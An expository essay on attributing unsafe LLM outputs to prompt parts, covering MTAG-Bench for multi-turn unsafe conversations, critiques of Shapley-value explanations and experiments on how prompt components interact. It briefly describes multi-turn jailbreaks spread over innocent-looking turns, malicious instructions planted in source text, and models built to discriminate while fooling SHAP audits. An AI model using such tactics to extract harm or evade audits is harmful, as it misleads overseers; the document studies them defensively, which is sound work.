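In a long conversation, the harmful request may be spread over many turns that each look innocent. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) introduces MTAG-Bench, a dataset of 4,167 conversations for finding which of the user's turns and phrases lead a model to give an unsafe answer. The main part has 1,217 unsafe and 1,217 benign conversations. Another 1,146 help to train a detector, and 587 harmless conversations that touch on risky subjects serve as a stress test.

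To label the evidence in an unsafe conversation, Subramanian and colleagues select user turns near the first unsafe response, along with earlier turns that may have led to it. They replace one turn, or a span of text within it, with neutral text. For example, they might replace a span with "the general topic being discussed". They then replay the conversation with the other user turns unchanged, and a judge model scores how unsafe the new responses are on a scale from 0 to 1. The replaced text counts as strong evidence if the score falls by at least 0.40, and as weak evidence if it falls by 0.25 to 0.40. The model always picks its most likely next word, and they discard the trial if replaying the unedited conversation doesn't reproduce the original exactly.

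These labels train MTAG-Probe, a model that reads a conversation and predicts which user turns and words are evidence, without any replays. On conversations it had not seen, it reached an F1 score of 63.6% for turns. (F1 is high only if a method finds most of the right turns and selects few wrong ones.) The model that had given the unsafe answer scored 35.6% when asked to pick the turns, and a safety judge scored 39.5%. Both marked evidence in more than 94% of the conversations that had none. The probe's false-alarm rate was 28.7% on the same measure, rising to 42.2% on the stress test.

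Subramanian and colleagues also compared the probe with two human annotators on the 117 test conversations that both annotators considered at least partly unsafe. In 116 of them, the probe selected a turn that each annotator had marked as essential. Ranking turns by the effect of masking each one, which amounts to using removal scores, did so in only 83. Redundancy among the turns could cause such misses.

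The main test deleted the 15% of the user's words that the probe ranked highest, then had the model answer again from the first edited turn. Two judges scored the replays of the 182 unsafe test conversations. One was the judge used to build the dataset, a different Mistral model for each of the dataset's two sources. The other was Gemma 4 31B, which was not used to build it. The percentages cover only the conversations whose final response the judge considered unsafe when the model replayed them without deletions.

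| Words deleted | Made safe, original judge (99 conversations) | Made safe, Gemma (51 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| ranked highest by MTAG-Probe | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| chosen at random | 49.5% | 43.1% |
| ranked highest by a list of risky words | 33.5% | 39.9% |

Random deletions are the right comparison because deleting words at random made almost half of the responses safe. Deleting the words the probe chose raised that share by 35 to 41 percentage points. Under a stricter test that considers every response after the deletion, not just the last, the probe's deletions worked in 55.8% of conversations according to the original judge and 70.4% according to Gemma, compared with about 27% for random deletions.

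Subramanian and colleagues also tried the deletions on outside conversations, this time without generating new responses. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, changed its label from unsafe to safe in 50.6% of cases, compared with 17.7% for random deletions. For ShieldGemma, another classifier, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%, respectively.

The deleted words make up a removal set that often works, but it hasn't been shown to be minimal. The share of words deleted was fixed at 15%, and a much smaller deletion might have been enough. The exact words may not matter much either, since most of the benefit came from finding the right turns. When the researchers moved the deletions to random places within the same turns, the probe's own safety verdict changed in 44.0% of conversations, compared with 48.4% for the original deletions.

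The original judge counted 99 of the 182 unedited replays as unsafe and the other judge, Gemma, counted 51, so in at least 48 conversations one judge saw a harmful response to prevent and the other didn't. The success rate was 84.3% under both, which is reassuring because the result doesn't seem to depend on how strict the judge is. But that rate represents about 83 conversations under the original judge and 43 under Gemma. The human annotators were more consistent, agreeing on whether the original outcome was unsafe in 90.7% of the 182 conversations.

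### The 579 conversations with no supported span

In 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations (48%), no replacement of a single span lowered the unsafe score by 0.25 or more. Redundant causes would produce this result, but the result alone doesn't establish that these conversations had them.

The appendix makes that conclusion hard to defend. The test set contained 86 of the 579 conversations, and the two annotators read all 86. They both considered the outcome at least partly unsafe in only 36 (41.9%), and neither did in 40. They both confirmed the harm in 84.2% of the conversations where span replacement had produced strong evidence. Many of the 86 probably had no harm to explain or for an edit to remove.

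Replacing a whole turn prevented the output in 21 of the 86 conversations where replacing a single span had not, including 12 of the 36 with confirmed harm. In those 12, two phrases in the same turn may each have been enough to produce the output, so that only replacing the whole turn removed both. In the other 24 conversations where both annotators confirmed the harm, about a fifth of the 117 confirmed cases in the test set, no single replacement prevented it.

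If separate turns were each enough to cause a confirmed harm, the conversation should be among these 24. But there are other ways to end up there. For the conversations with pre-written user turns, the search considered at most four user turns and six spans, although the average conversation in the main part of the dataset has almost nine user turns, so it may have missed the one that mattered. One of the neutral replacements for a whole turn was "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?", which could lead a model to repeat harmful material from earlier in the conversation. Replacing pairs of turns in the 24 conversations would show how many involved redundancy. (Joint need can't explain them, because any single replacement would then have worked.)

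### Removals that work in the wrong place

Removing part of a prompt can prevent an output without showing what should be fixed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. The system might not have warned him if he were a woman, but he can't do much with that information. Goethals and colleagues likewise distinguish between finding what in a prompt led to the output and deciding what to do about it. Removing the word "under" might prevent a harmful output, for example, but banning the word would not be a sensible way to make a chatbot safer.

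The choice of components also limits which faults an analyst can find. MTAG-Probe can select only what users wrote, not a system prompt, a retrieved document or one of the model's earlier replies. Subramanian and colleagues list this as a limitation. Deleting a user's words may prevent an unsafe answer that the model should have refused to give anyway. A list of removals also can't include a safeguard that was missing from the prompt, even if adding one sentence would have prevented the harm.

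Fernández-Loría and colleagues solve this by giving each change a cost and searching first for the sets of changes that achieve the most at the lowest cost. Changing the patient's sex gets an infinite cost, so the search turns to his daily habits. This answers Levine's question about which intervention is actually available, which he raised about attributable fractions, but it makes the explanation depend on who is asking. With a limit of 5 harmful answers per 100, the operator will be given the line as the explanation, while a moderator on the social network, who can remove hateful posts but can't edit the system prompt, will be given the thread.

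## Whether the Shapley conditions suit the question being asked

The operator and the moderator both want to know what removing a component would achieve, and they can't learn that from a Shapley value. In each row of the following table, the full prompt produces 12 harmful answers per 100, a prompt with neither component produces none, and the line and the thread have equal effects.

| | Line only | Thread only | Both | Shapley values | Harm after deleting the line |
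|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint need | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| Plain addition | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Redundancy | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

The line's share is one half in every row, but deleting the line removes the harm under joint need, halves it under addition and leaves it unchanged under redundancy.

The result in these three cases holds whenever the line and the thread each produce the same number of harmful answers, x, when present alone. The line adds x if it comes first and 12 − x if it comes second, so its share is the average, 6, whatever x is. If x is 15, because each component reduces the other's effect, deleting the line raises the harm from 12 to 15, but the line's share is still one half.

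The running example has the same gap. Its rates are 1 with neither component, 4 with the line alone, 3 with the thread alone and 12 with both, which gives the line a share of 6 and the thread a share of 5. If the line alone produced 7 and the thread alone 6, the shares would be the same, but the line's removal score would be 6 instead of 9. With twelve components there are 4,096 rates, and fixing the twelve shares and the background rate leaves 4,083 degrees of freedom.

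Every summary leaves something out, so an omission is an objection only if people needed the missing information. Several critics in machine learning think people usually do need it.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses models that make predictions from features, such as an applicant's income or postcode. The first problem it describes arises before any averaging, when the analyst computes v(S). This requires the model's prediction from the features in S alone, but most models need a value for every feature. The analyst therefore has to fill in the missing values, and there are two main ways to do so.

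The *interventional* method draws values for the missing features independently of the features that remain, which can create inputs that could never occur. If a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, almost every independent draw breaks that rule, and the model's answer depends on how it extrapolates to inputs unlike any in its training. Dishonest developers can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, so the resulting explanations look fair.

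The *conditional* way draws the missing values from cases with similar remaining features. This keeps the inputs realistic, but a feature that the model ignores can get a score because it predicts one that the model uses. For example, suppose that the operator's line is in every prompt and the model ignores timestamps. Half of all prompts arrive at night, and hostile threads make up half of the night-time prompts but only a tenth of the daytime ones. The expected harm is 6.4 across all prompts and 8 across night-time prompts. In a night-time prompt with a hostile thread, the timestamp therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.8, even though deleting it would change nothing.

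Some researchers want to give credit to features the model doesn't use, because this can expose a lender's model that uses postcodes as a proxy for race. Others regard such credit as a paradox. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, since the conditional method also requires the analyst to model how all the features are related, and its scores change when the analyst counts two copies of the same information as two features.

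The dilemma is milder for a system prompt. An operator can delete a line and deploy the shortened prompt, so the edited input is a real one, and the interventional definition describes what the operator would actually do. The definition suits conversations less well, because a thread with one turn cut from the middle may be one that no users would write.

### The price of adding up

They also object to additivity, the condition that the scores for a sum of two games must equal the sum of the scores for each game. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player condition. Without additivity, other rules become possible, including one that gives nothing to features that have no effect and divides the total equally among the rest. If the line adds 3 harmful answers and the thread adds 2, with no interaction, this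 rule gives them 2.5 each, so the scores don't show which matters more.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as unhelpful for models that multiply their features. If the features are independent and average zero, the expected product is zero whenever any feature is missing. The prediction therefore depends on having all of them, and each gets an equal share. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each scores 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the smaller feature doubles the product, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by only 1%.

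Young's theorem answers part of this, because it derives the same rule without assuming additivity. The multiplication example is also much weaker for prompts, because a component that is either present or absent has no size for the score to overlook. Under joint need, the line and the thread have equal effects, so equal scores hide no difference between the two. Equal scores do hide the difference between joint need and the other rows of the table, but favoring one symmetrical component over the other could not reveal it either.

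### What people want explanations for

Kumar and colleagues' broader complaint is that Shapley values don't match the reasons people ask for explanations. They take these reasons from work by Selbst and Barocas: respect for the person affected, guidance on how to get a different result, and a basis for debating whether the model's rules are justified.

People usually explain an event by contrasting it with something that didn't happen. Shapley values also involve a contrast, since they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, but there may be no actual case with the average prediction. An analyst of prompts can often avoid this problem by choosing the components well. For Grok, the natural contrast was the input before the July update. If the analyst treats the eleven appended lines as the components and keeps everything else fixed, the scores add up to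 exactly the change that the update made.

The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people favour necessary causes over sufficient ones. Kumar and colleagues quote an illustration from a 2019 survey by Miller, in which a beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at a certain temperature. People asked why this beetle has longer wings than another cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues consider this fundamentally at odds with splitting the outcome among all three causes. But the conflict is smaller than they suggest, because the beetle example has the same structure as the line with two hostile posts, and the Shapley value gives the temperature two thirds and each mutation one sixth. This ranking agrees with Lipton's, though it is still disputed whether the mutations should get any share.

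The objection about guidance is harder to answer. Suppose a model gives a person the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is 2. Because their x is above average and has a large positive Shapley value, they might well try to raise it further. That would lower their score, because 2 is the maximum.

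Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP, the best-known tool for computing Shapley scores, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. In another, managers approved of a model because its most important features matched their intuitions. Both studies are about how people read the scores, and better labels might help. But they undermine the defence that everybody knows the scores are only a convention.

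Kumar and colleagues would still keep Shapley scores for "narrowly constrained settings where they admit a clear interpretation". A prompt with a few components and a measured harm function is arguably such a setting, provided each score is interpreted as the average effect of adding a component across all orders, not as the effect of deleting it.

### Why the scores can be no better than guessing

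*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formally proves the complaint about guidance for any scoring method that is both complete and linear.

A method is *complete* if the scores always add up to the model's output for the given input minus its average output over some baseline set of inputs. This is the efficiency condition, with the baseline average in place of v(∅). A method is *linear* if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. SHAP meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

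The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature changes slightly. For example, the output might rise as the feature increases, or it might fall. The user's *specificity* is the probability of correctly concluding "rises", in the worst case among all models that rise. The *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly concluding "falls", in the worst case among all models that fall. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

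specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every possible way of drawing a conclusion from the scores. Somebody who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so the scores guarantee nothing better than that.

The first assumption is that the feature varies continuously around the input and the baseline includes some values outside the small range that the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough that models which behave the same way inside that range can behave in many different ways outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second requirement, but a class of only linear models does not.

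The proof relies on our freedom to change the model's behavior outside the range. Suppose a model has one feature and returns 5 for the input in question. By completeness, the feature's score is 5 minus the baseline average. We can bend the model's curve far from the input until that average is 3, which makes the score 2 and leaves the curve near the input unchanged. We can do this to a model that rises at the input and to another that falls there, so that both have a score of 2. If a user who sees a 2 concludes "falls" with probability p and "rises" otherwise, the user is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. When there are more features, we let the output depend only on the one in question, and linearity guarantees that its score is the same as before.

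This is a worst case, and the scores might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random. This family is too limited for the theorem to apply, but for suitable baselines the sign of the score still disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to guess whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but on the three image datasets no method clearly beat guessing.

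The theorem doesn't apply directly to a prompt component that is either present or absent, because it requires features that take more than a few values. Scores computed from gradients on a token's embedding are closer to the theorem's setting. The three-row table makes the same point for deletion, since its harm functions differ in the respect the user cares about but give the components the same shares.

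A Shapley value of zero also doesn't show that a component has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's measured result. The same inference can fail for a prompt. Suppose the bot gives 5 harmful answers per 100 with neither component, 1 with only the line, 8 with only the thread and 12 with both. The line makes the bot politer in calm conversations, which prevents 4 harmful answers, and nastier in hostile threads, which adds 4. Its Shapley value is 0, but deleting it from the full prompt would prevent 4 harmful answers per 100.

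Such cancellation requires a component that sometimes reduces harm. If no component ever does, a Shapley value of zero means that the component has no effect in any combination. A small value also limits the removal score, which has a weight of 1/n in the average over orders and so can be at most n times the Shapley value. In a prompt with twelve components, one with a Shapley value of 0.1 can have a removal score of at most 1.2. An analyst can't assume that no component reduces harm if the prompt contains safety instructions, but can check by running the combinations.

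A defender can point out that the theorem is about people who have only the scores. Anyone who can run the model can test the question directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They estimate that, for a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether it responds to small changes in any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The effect of deleting part of a prompt is far easier to test, since that takes only two versions of the prompt.

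Rival kinds of explanation have the same problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction reveals. They prove that SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactual explanations, which name a nearby input that would have changed the outcome, are also not informative about differentiable functions in general. Both kinds become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that the tree is shallow or that the function can't change too steeply.

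Günther and colleagues propose adding information about how stable the model is. For a prompt, the most useful addition to the published shares is the size of the interactions between its parts. If the parts don't interact, each part's share equals its removal score, and the reader can use it to predict the effect of deleting that part.

### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

Another criticism of Shapley values comes from comparing them with minimal sufficient sets. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, and *irrelevant* otherwise. They searched small functions of yes-or-no features and found many cases where the Shapley values contradict this classification.

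One function returns the second feature if the first is 1, and the third feature if the first is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), it returns the second feature, which is 0. Fixing the first two features guarantees this result, so the third is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still 1/8, because Huang and Marques-Silva average over all possible values of the missing features. When the first feature is missing, it might be 0, in which case the third would matter. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature is relevant, since it belongs to a minimal set of features that guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0.

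*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives an example where an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. The function has four features and returns 1 only if the fourth is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the first three features guarantee an output of 0, so the fourth is irrelevant.

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
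| first | yes | −0.12 |
| second | yes | −0.12 |
| third | yes | −0.12 |
| fourth | no | 0.17 |

The fourth feature scores highly because the function can't return 1 unless that feature is 1. When the others are unknown, learning that the fourth is 1 doubles the chance that the function returns 1. For this input, however, the values of the other three features already make an output of 1 impossible. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features, provided there are four or more.

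*The Explanation Game* (2025) suggests that results like these cast doubt on the conclusions of thousands of papers that use SHAP. Whether they do depends on what the papers used SHAP for. The fourth feature isn't a null player, because it changes the average in some combinations, so giving it a score breaks none of the Shapley conditions. The examples do refute the belief that the scores rank features by their role in guaranteeing this particular prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva can fairly reply that people do believe this, and they quote early advocates who described the scores as measuring a feature's influence on the prediction.

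The same thing can happen with prompts, even when components are deleted rather than averaged over. If four components behave like the four features, with "present" for 1 and "absent" for 0, the fourth gets 1/4 and the others get −1/12 each. But the example depends on components that sometimes prevent the harm. If no component ever does, and the operator classes each version of the prompt only as over or under a limit, then a component has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant components always score zero.

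### Changing the value function

This is close to the repair that Huang and Marques-Silva later proposed with Létoffé in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). There they blame only the value function to which people apply Shapley's rule, and no longer the rule itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also notes that the choice of value function substantially affects the scores.

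One example is a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it returns −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), changing the first feature alters the output, but changing only the second does not. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average output by 1/4 when the second is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 when the second is already fixed at 1. These effects cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second's is 1/4.

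Létoffé and colleagues replace the average with a v(S) that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees an output close enough to the original, and 0 otherwise. Fixing the first feature guarantees this and fixing the second doesn't, so the first now scores 1 and the second 0. They prove that under this definition a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

For some classes of model, the usual scores are fast to compute but computing the repaired ones is NP-hard, a trade-off Huang and Marques-Silva had predicted in their first paper. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a faster version, which runs the ordinary SHAP tool on a yes-or-no signal for whether the output stays close to the original. On six decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the faster version never did. The trees came from earlier work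 on SHAP's failures, so 43 in 112 is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. The faster version is also not guaranteed to avoid the problem on other models.

The same researchers' later overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), still recommends the corrected scores. For a prompt with twelve components, they add no significant computational burden beyond the 4,096 versions that an exact Shapley value already requires. A more serious drawback is that the test ignores amounts, as any fixed limit on harmful answers does.

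The repair also fails to resolve the original difficulty. Létoffé and colleagues prove that their scores are the same whether one starts from sets that guarantee the output or from sets whose alteration could change it. Exchanging these two kinds of set turns joint need into redundancy, and vice versa. With two components, the corrected scores are therefore one half each in both cases, and a reader still can't tell whether deleting one component would be enough to change the output.

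### Choosing a test for each use

These results show that a score designed for one purpose can fail at another, but they don't make the score false. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which conditions one prefers. This is a good reply to someone who calls the results a refutation, but a weaker one to someone with a specific decision to make, because a convention can be consistent and still be useless for that decision.

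With few components, a better reply is to publish the whole harm function alongside the shares. Four components need only sixteen rates, and readers can use these to work out any removal score, minimal set or interaction that the shares leave out. The shares contain nothing that isn't in the rates, so the reason for reporting them as well has to come from how they will be used.

Suppose we are dividing responsibility to decide what to delete from a prompt. The prompt contains two copies of an instruction, and 10 answers in 100 are harmful if at least one copy is present. An unrelated third line adds 2 more harmful answers per 100.

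| | Each copy | Third line |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | 2 |
| Removal score | 0 | 2 |

An operator who is willing to make one deletion should delete the third line. The removal scores point to it, while the Shapley values point to one of the copies, whose deletion would achieve nothing. If the operator is willing to make two deletions, the Shapley values give the better advice. The two highest belong to the copies, and deleting both prevents 10 harmful answers, while following the removal scores would prevent only 2. Analysts can settle this kind of question by experiment: let each method choose the deletions, make them, and measure how far the harm falls. (With only two components the methods can't disagree about the order, because the gap between the Shapley values always equals the gap between the removal scores.)

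If the purpose is to inform readers, researchers should test the method on readers. They could give one group the shares and another the rates, ask both to predict the effects of certain deletions, and compare their accuracy. Kumar and colleagues cite a similar experiment, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

Measuring what happens when parts of the prompt are deleted cannot show that 6 and 5 is the wrong division of a fixed total of 11. The people affected by the division can only decide whether they accept the conditions that produce it, and they should decide before they know who will be assigned the larger share.

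## How strongly prompt components interact in language models

If each part of a prompt contributed a fixed amount of harm regardless of the other parts, the different scores for dividing responsibility would agree. The choice of score therefore matters only to the extent that the parts of real prompts interact.

Several teams have measured how strongly prompt components interact, usually by running a model on many combinations of components and fitting an additive formula, in which each component contributes a fixed amount whenever it is present. Whatever the formula misses is interaction or noise. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a particular response or whether an answer was correct, and few measured harm.

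### The case that additive scores are enough

ContextCite (2024) is still the best evidence for simple scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on answers and summaries by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The components were the sentences of the source text, and the outcome was the model's probability of generating the original statement. For each example, they fitted their sparse additive formula to the results of 32 to 256 random deletions. Even with 32 deletions, the formula predicted the effects of new deletions better than attention weights, gradients or text similarity did. The advantage held in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B.

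The method also did well at finding malicious instructions planted in the source text, giving them the highest score about 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B and 85% to 90% of the time for Phi-3-mini. This is the easiest case for an additive formula because a single component dominates.

These results are weaker evidence against interactions than they seem. The formula predicts the log-odds of the response because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the method to score tokens, also predicts log-odds and calls them a more natural target for a linear formula. The choice is reasonable, but as the line and the thread show, an additive formula can fit the log-odds well even when there is a large surplus of harmful answers.

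The accuracy test is also lenient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check whether the summed scores of the sentences left in each altered context rank the contexts in the same order as the measured probabilities. In the running example, additive scores of 5 for the thread and 6 for the line rank the four prompts correctly (neither, thread, line, both), despite the interaction. So a high rank correlation is good evidence that a method finds the important sentences, but it doesn't show that they act separately.

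The fit also depends on the size of the components. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower rank correlations when they scored single words instead of sentences, on questions that need counting or sums. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. The second explanation is consistent with the gains in faithfulness that Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues got from modelling interactions, though some of their inputs were divided into sentences.

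*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) presents a later method that keeps the additive assumption. The paper acknowledges that the method may miss synergies between segments, but argues that the uncertainty about the scores captures interactions implicitly. In one example with 11 segments, the estimated scores of two segments on the same subject had a correlation of 0.18. This is weak evidence about how the segments interact, because in a standard linear model such correlations depend on which segments the method tested together. The outputs affect the correlations only by influencing what the method tests next.

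### Examples, formats and personas

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tested every combination of prompt components for a very small task, the sum "3+2=". Each prompt included at most one of seven short instructions and any subset of ten worked examples, five of them wrong. They gave all 8,192 prompts to Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B and measured the probability that the next token was "5", relative to its probability with the sum alone.

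An additive formula explained 72% of the variation in probability for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. The probabilities were exact, not estimated from samples, so interactions must account for almost all of the remaining 28% and 24%. Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the figures to about 85% and 80%. The formula did not include interactions between an instruction and an example, which may explain some of the rest.

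The clearest pattern was partial redundancy. When Lauziere and colleagues kept only the statistically significant terms, most pairs of wrong examples had a positive interaction (11 of 14 for Mistral, 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), meaning that the two examples together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. They also found that the additive coefficients correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 and above, and took this as support for the method. The correlation supports the arithmetic but is little evidence about interactions, since the two kinds of score also match for the line and the thread.

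Components can also do more damage together than apart. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) varied three features of a coding prompt: the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona (none, a developer or a senior expert) and the urgency (none, moderate or extreme). They tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models, for a total of 22,140 runs, and measured the share of problems solved.

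Adding the features' separate effects to the baseline gave a predicted result for each prompt with all three features. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored 3 to 12 percentage points below these predictions. The largest shortfall, 12.2 points or about 20 problems, was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The two GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, and structured formats improved the results of the reasoning model o3-mini.

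Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the separate effects, so the result also includes every pairwise interaction. An interaction between JSON and the persona could produce the whole shortfall without urgency contributing. In either case, someone testing one feature at a time would have missed the shortfall.

### All 32 combinations of five instructions

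In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) studied agent scaffolding, the text that developers add to a prompt to help a model work through a task in steps. The five components were instructions for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on 100 questions that require facts from several articles, and scored how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one (given here on a scale of 0 to 100). Liu also ran tests on maths problems and other models, but none on harm.

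The results seem to support additive scores. For the 8B model, an additive formula explained 91.6% of the variation across the 32 combinations. Adding terms for all ten pairs of components raised this to 93.7%, but the formula then predicted combinations left out of the fit less well (75%, against 87% for the additive formula). Liu concludes that the effects are primarily additive and that developers can assess each component independently.

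That conclusion depends heavily on one component. Tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation in the published scores. The tool-use text also told the model how to submit an answer, and no combination without it reached a score of 10. Among the 16 combinations that include tool use, the additive effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variation. The rest is a mix of interaction and noise, and much of it may be noise, because these 16 scores vary about as much as a single combination's score did from run to run.

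Some of the combinations show how much the interaction depends on the run and on the model.

| Components | 8B, one run | 8B, average of ten runs | 70B, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool use | 28.4 | 23.3 | 36.9 |
| tool use and reasoning | 21.7 | 21.5 | 39.1 |
| tool use and reflection | 21.2 | 19.3 | 44.1 |
| all three | 27.1 | 22.0 | 44.1 |
| Interaction of reasoning and reflection | +12.6 | +4.5 | −2.2 |

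In the first run of the 8B model, reasoning and reflection alone each lowered the score by about 7 points, but together they lowered it by only 1.3. When averaged over ten runs, the interaction is almost two thirds smaller, and is roughly two standard errors above zero if the scores vary independently.

Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 7.2 points (4.0 over ten runs) but raised the 70B model's by 7.2. Liu warns that the two models differ in more than size, and the 70B model ran only once, with compressed weights. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations with tool use all scored between 39.5 and 39.8, so adding other components to tool use barely changed the score, leaving almost no effect to divide among them.

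Liu also tested for *submodularity*, the formal version of diminishing returns. A score is submodular if adding a component to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. Five components allow 325 such comparisons, and 183 of them (56%) violated the condition. This is less striking than it sounds. If the components were perfectly additive, noise alone would produce violations about half the time, and Liu's 95% interval, 43% to 66%, includes that. Liu relies more on the ratio of the two gains, which has a median of 0.52 where submodularity requires at least 1. But ratios of small, noisy gains also tend to fall below 1. (Nor do violations measure interaction in general, because redundant components interact strongly and still satisfy the condition.)

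In 18 of the 20 largest violations, a component that lowered the score in the smaller set raised it in the larger one. For example, reasoning lowered the score by 6.8 points when added to tool use alone, but raised it by 9.4 points, from 16.0 to 25.4, when planning and reflection were also present. However, the combination that scored 25.4 averaged only 17.0 over ten runs. Reversals like this one need to be checked with repeated runs before anyone tries to explain them.

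### Words whose interactions depend on the template

Strong interactions are easier to find among the words of a single question. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (August 2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They treated each word of the question and its options as a component, masked every possible subset, and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer. A question with 13 words, counting its options, has 8,192 masked versions. They then computed the Harsanyi dividend of every set of words and a corresponding score for words that can substitute for one another.

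The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce the model's output across all the masked versions. Many of these interactions involve several words, so the effects of individual words can't simply be added together. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, one strong interaction joined "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs". A fixed score for "NOT" could hardly capture its effect, which depends on what it negates.

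Qin and colleagues then changed the surrounding template in ways that ought not to matter, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In their example, the four-word interaction fell from 0.52 to −0.06, while the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed (0.62 to 0.61). When a template change altered the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept the same sign and roughly the same size. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

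Larger sets of words were less stable, perhaps partly because their dividends accumulate more small errors. Fine-tuning, larger models and worked examples in the prompt all reduced the instability, but mainly for small sets.

This complicates the proposal to score combinations, because an interaction score may be exact for one wording and wrong for a trivial variant of it. Liu found a similar sensitivity to wording with whole instructions. When the same six combinations were ranked under three paraphrases of the scaffolding, the rankings correlated at only 0.14 to 0.49, although tool use alone beat the full set under all three.

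### Experiments on harmful requests

The experiments most relevant to harm mostly don't test the combinations of changes that would reveal an interaction. In *SoK* (December 2025), Zhao, Li and Sun took two kinds of prompts, 500 of each, that had drawn harmful answers from three open models. They replaced one token at a time with padding and had GPT-4o judge the new answers. For one kind of prompt, at least one replacement prevented the harm in 70% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. For the other kind, at least one did so in 28% to 36% of cases. So the effects of single tokens were concentrated in some prompts and spread thinly in others.

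A prompt counts as changed here if any of its replacements works, so a longer prompt has more chances to count, and occasional errors by the judge would inflate the figures. The test also can't show whether a decisive token acted alone or needed others. Where no single replacement worked, the tokens may have been redundant, or the harm may have depended a little on many of them. Either could also explain the conversations in MTAG-Bench that no single replacement made safe.

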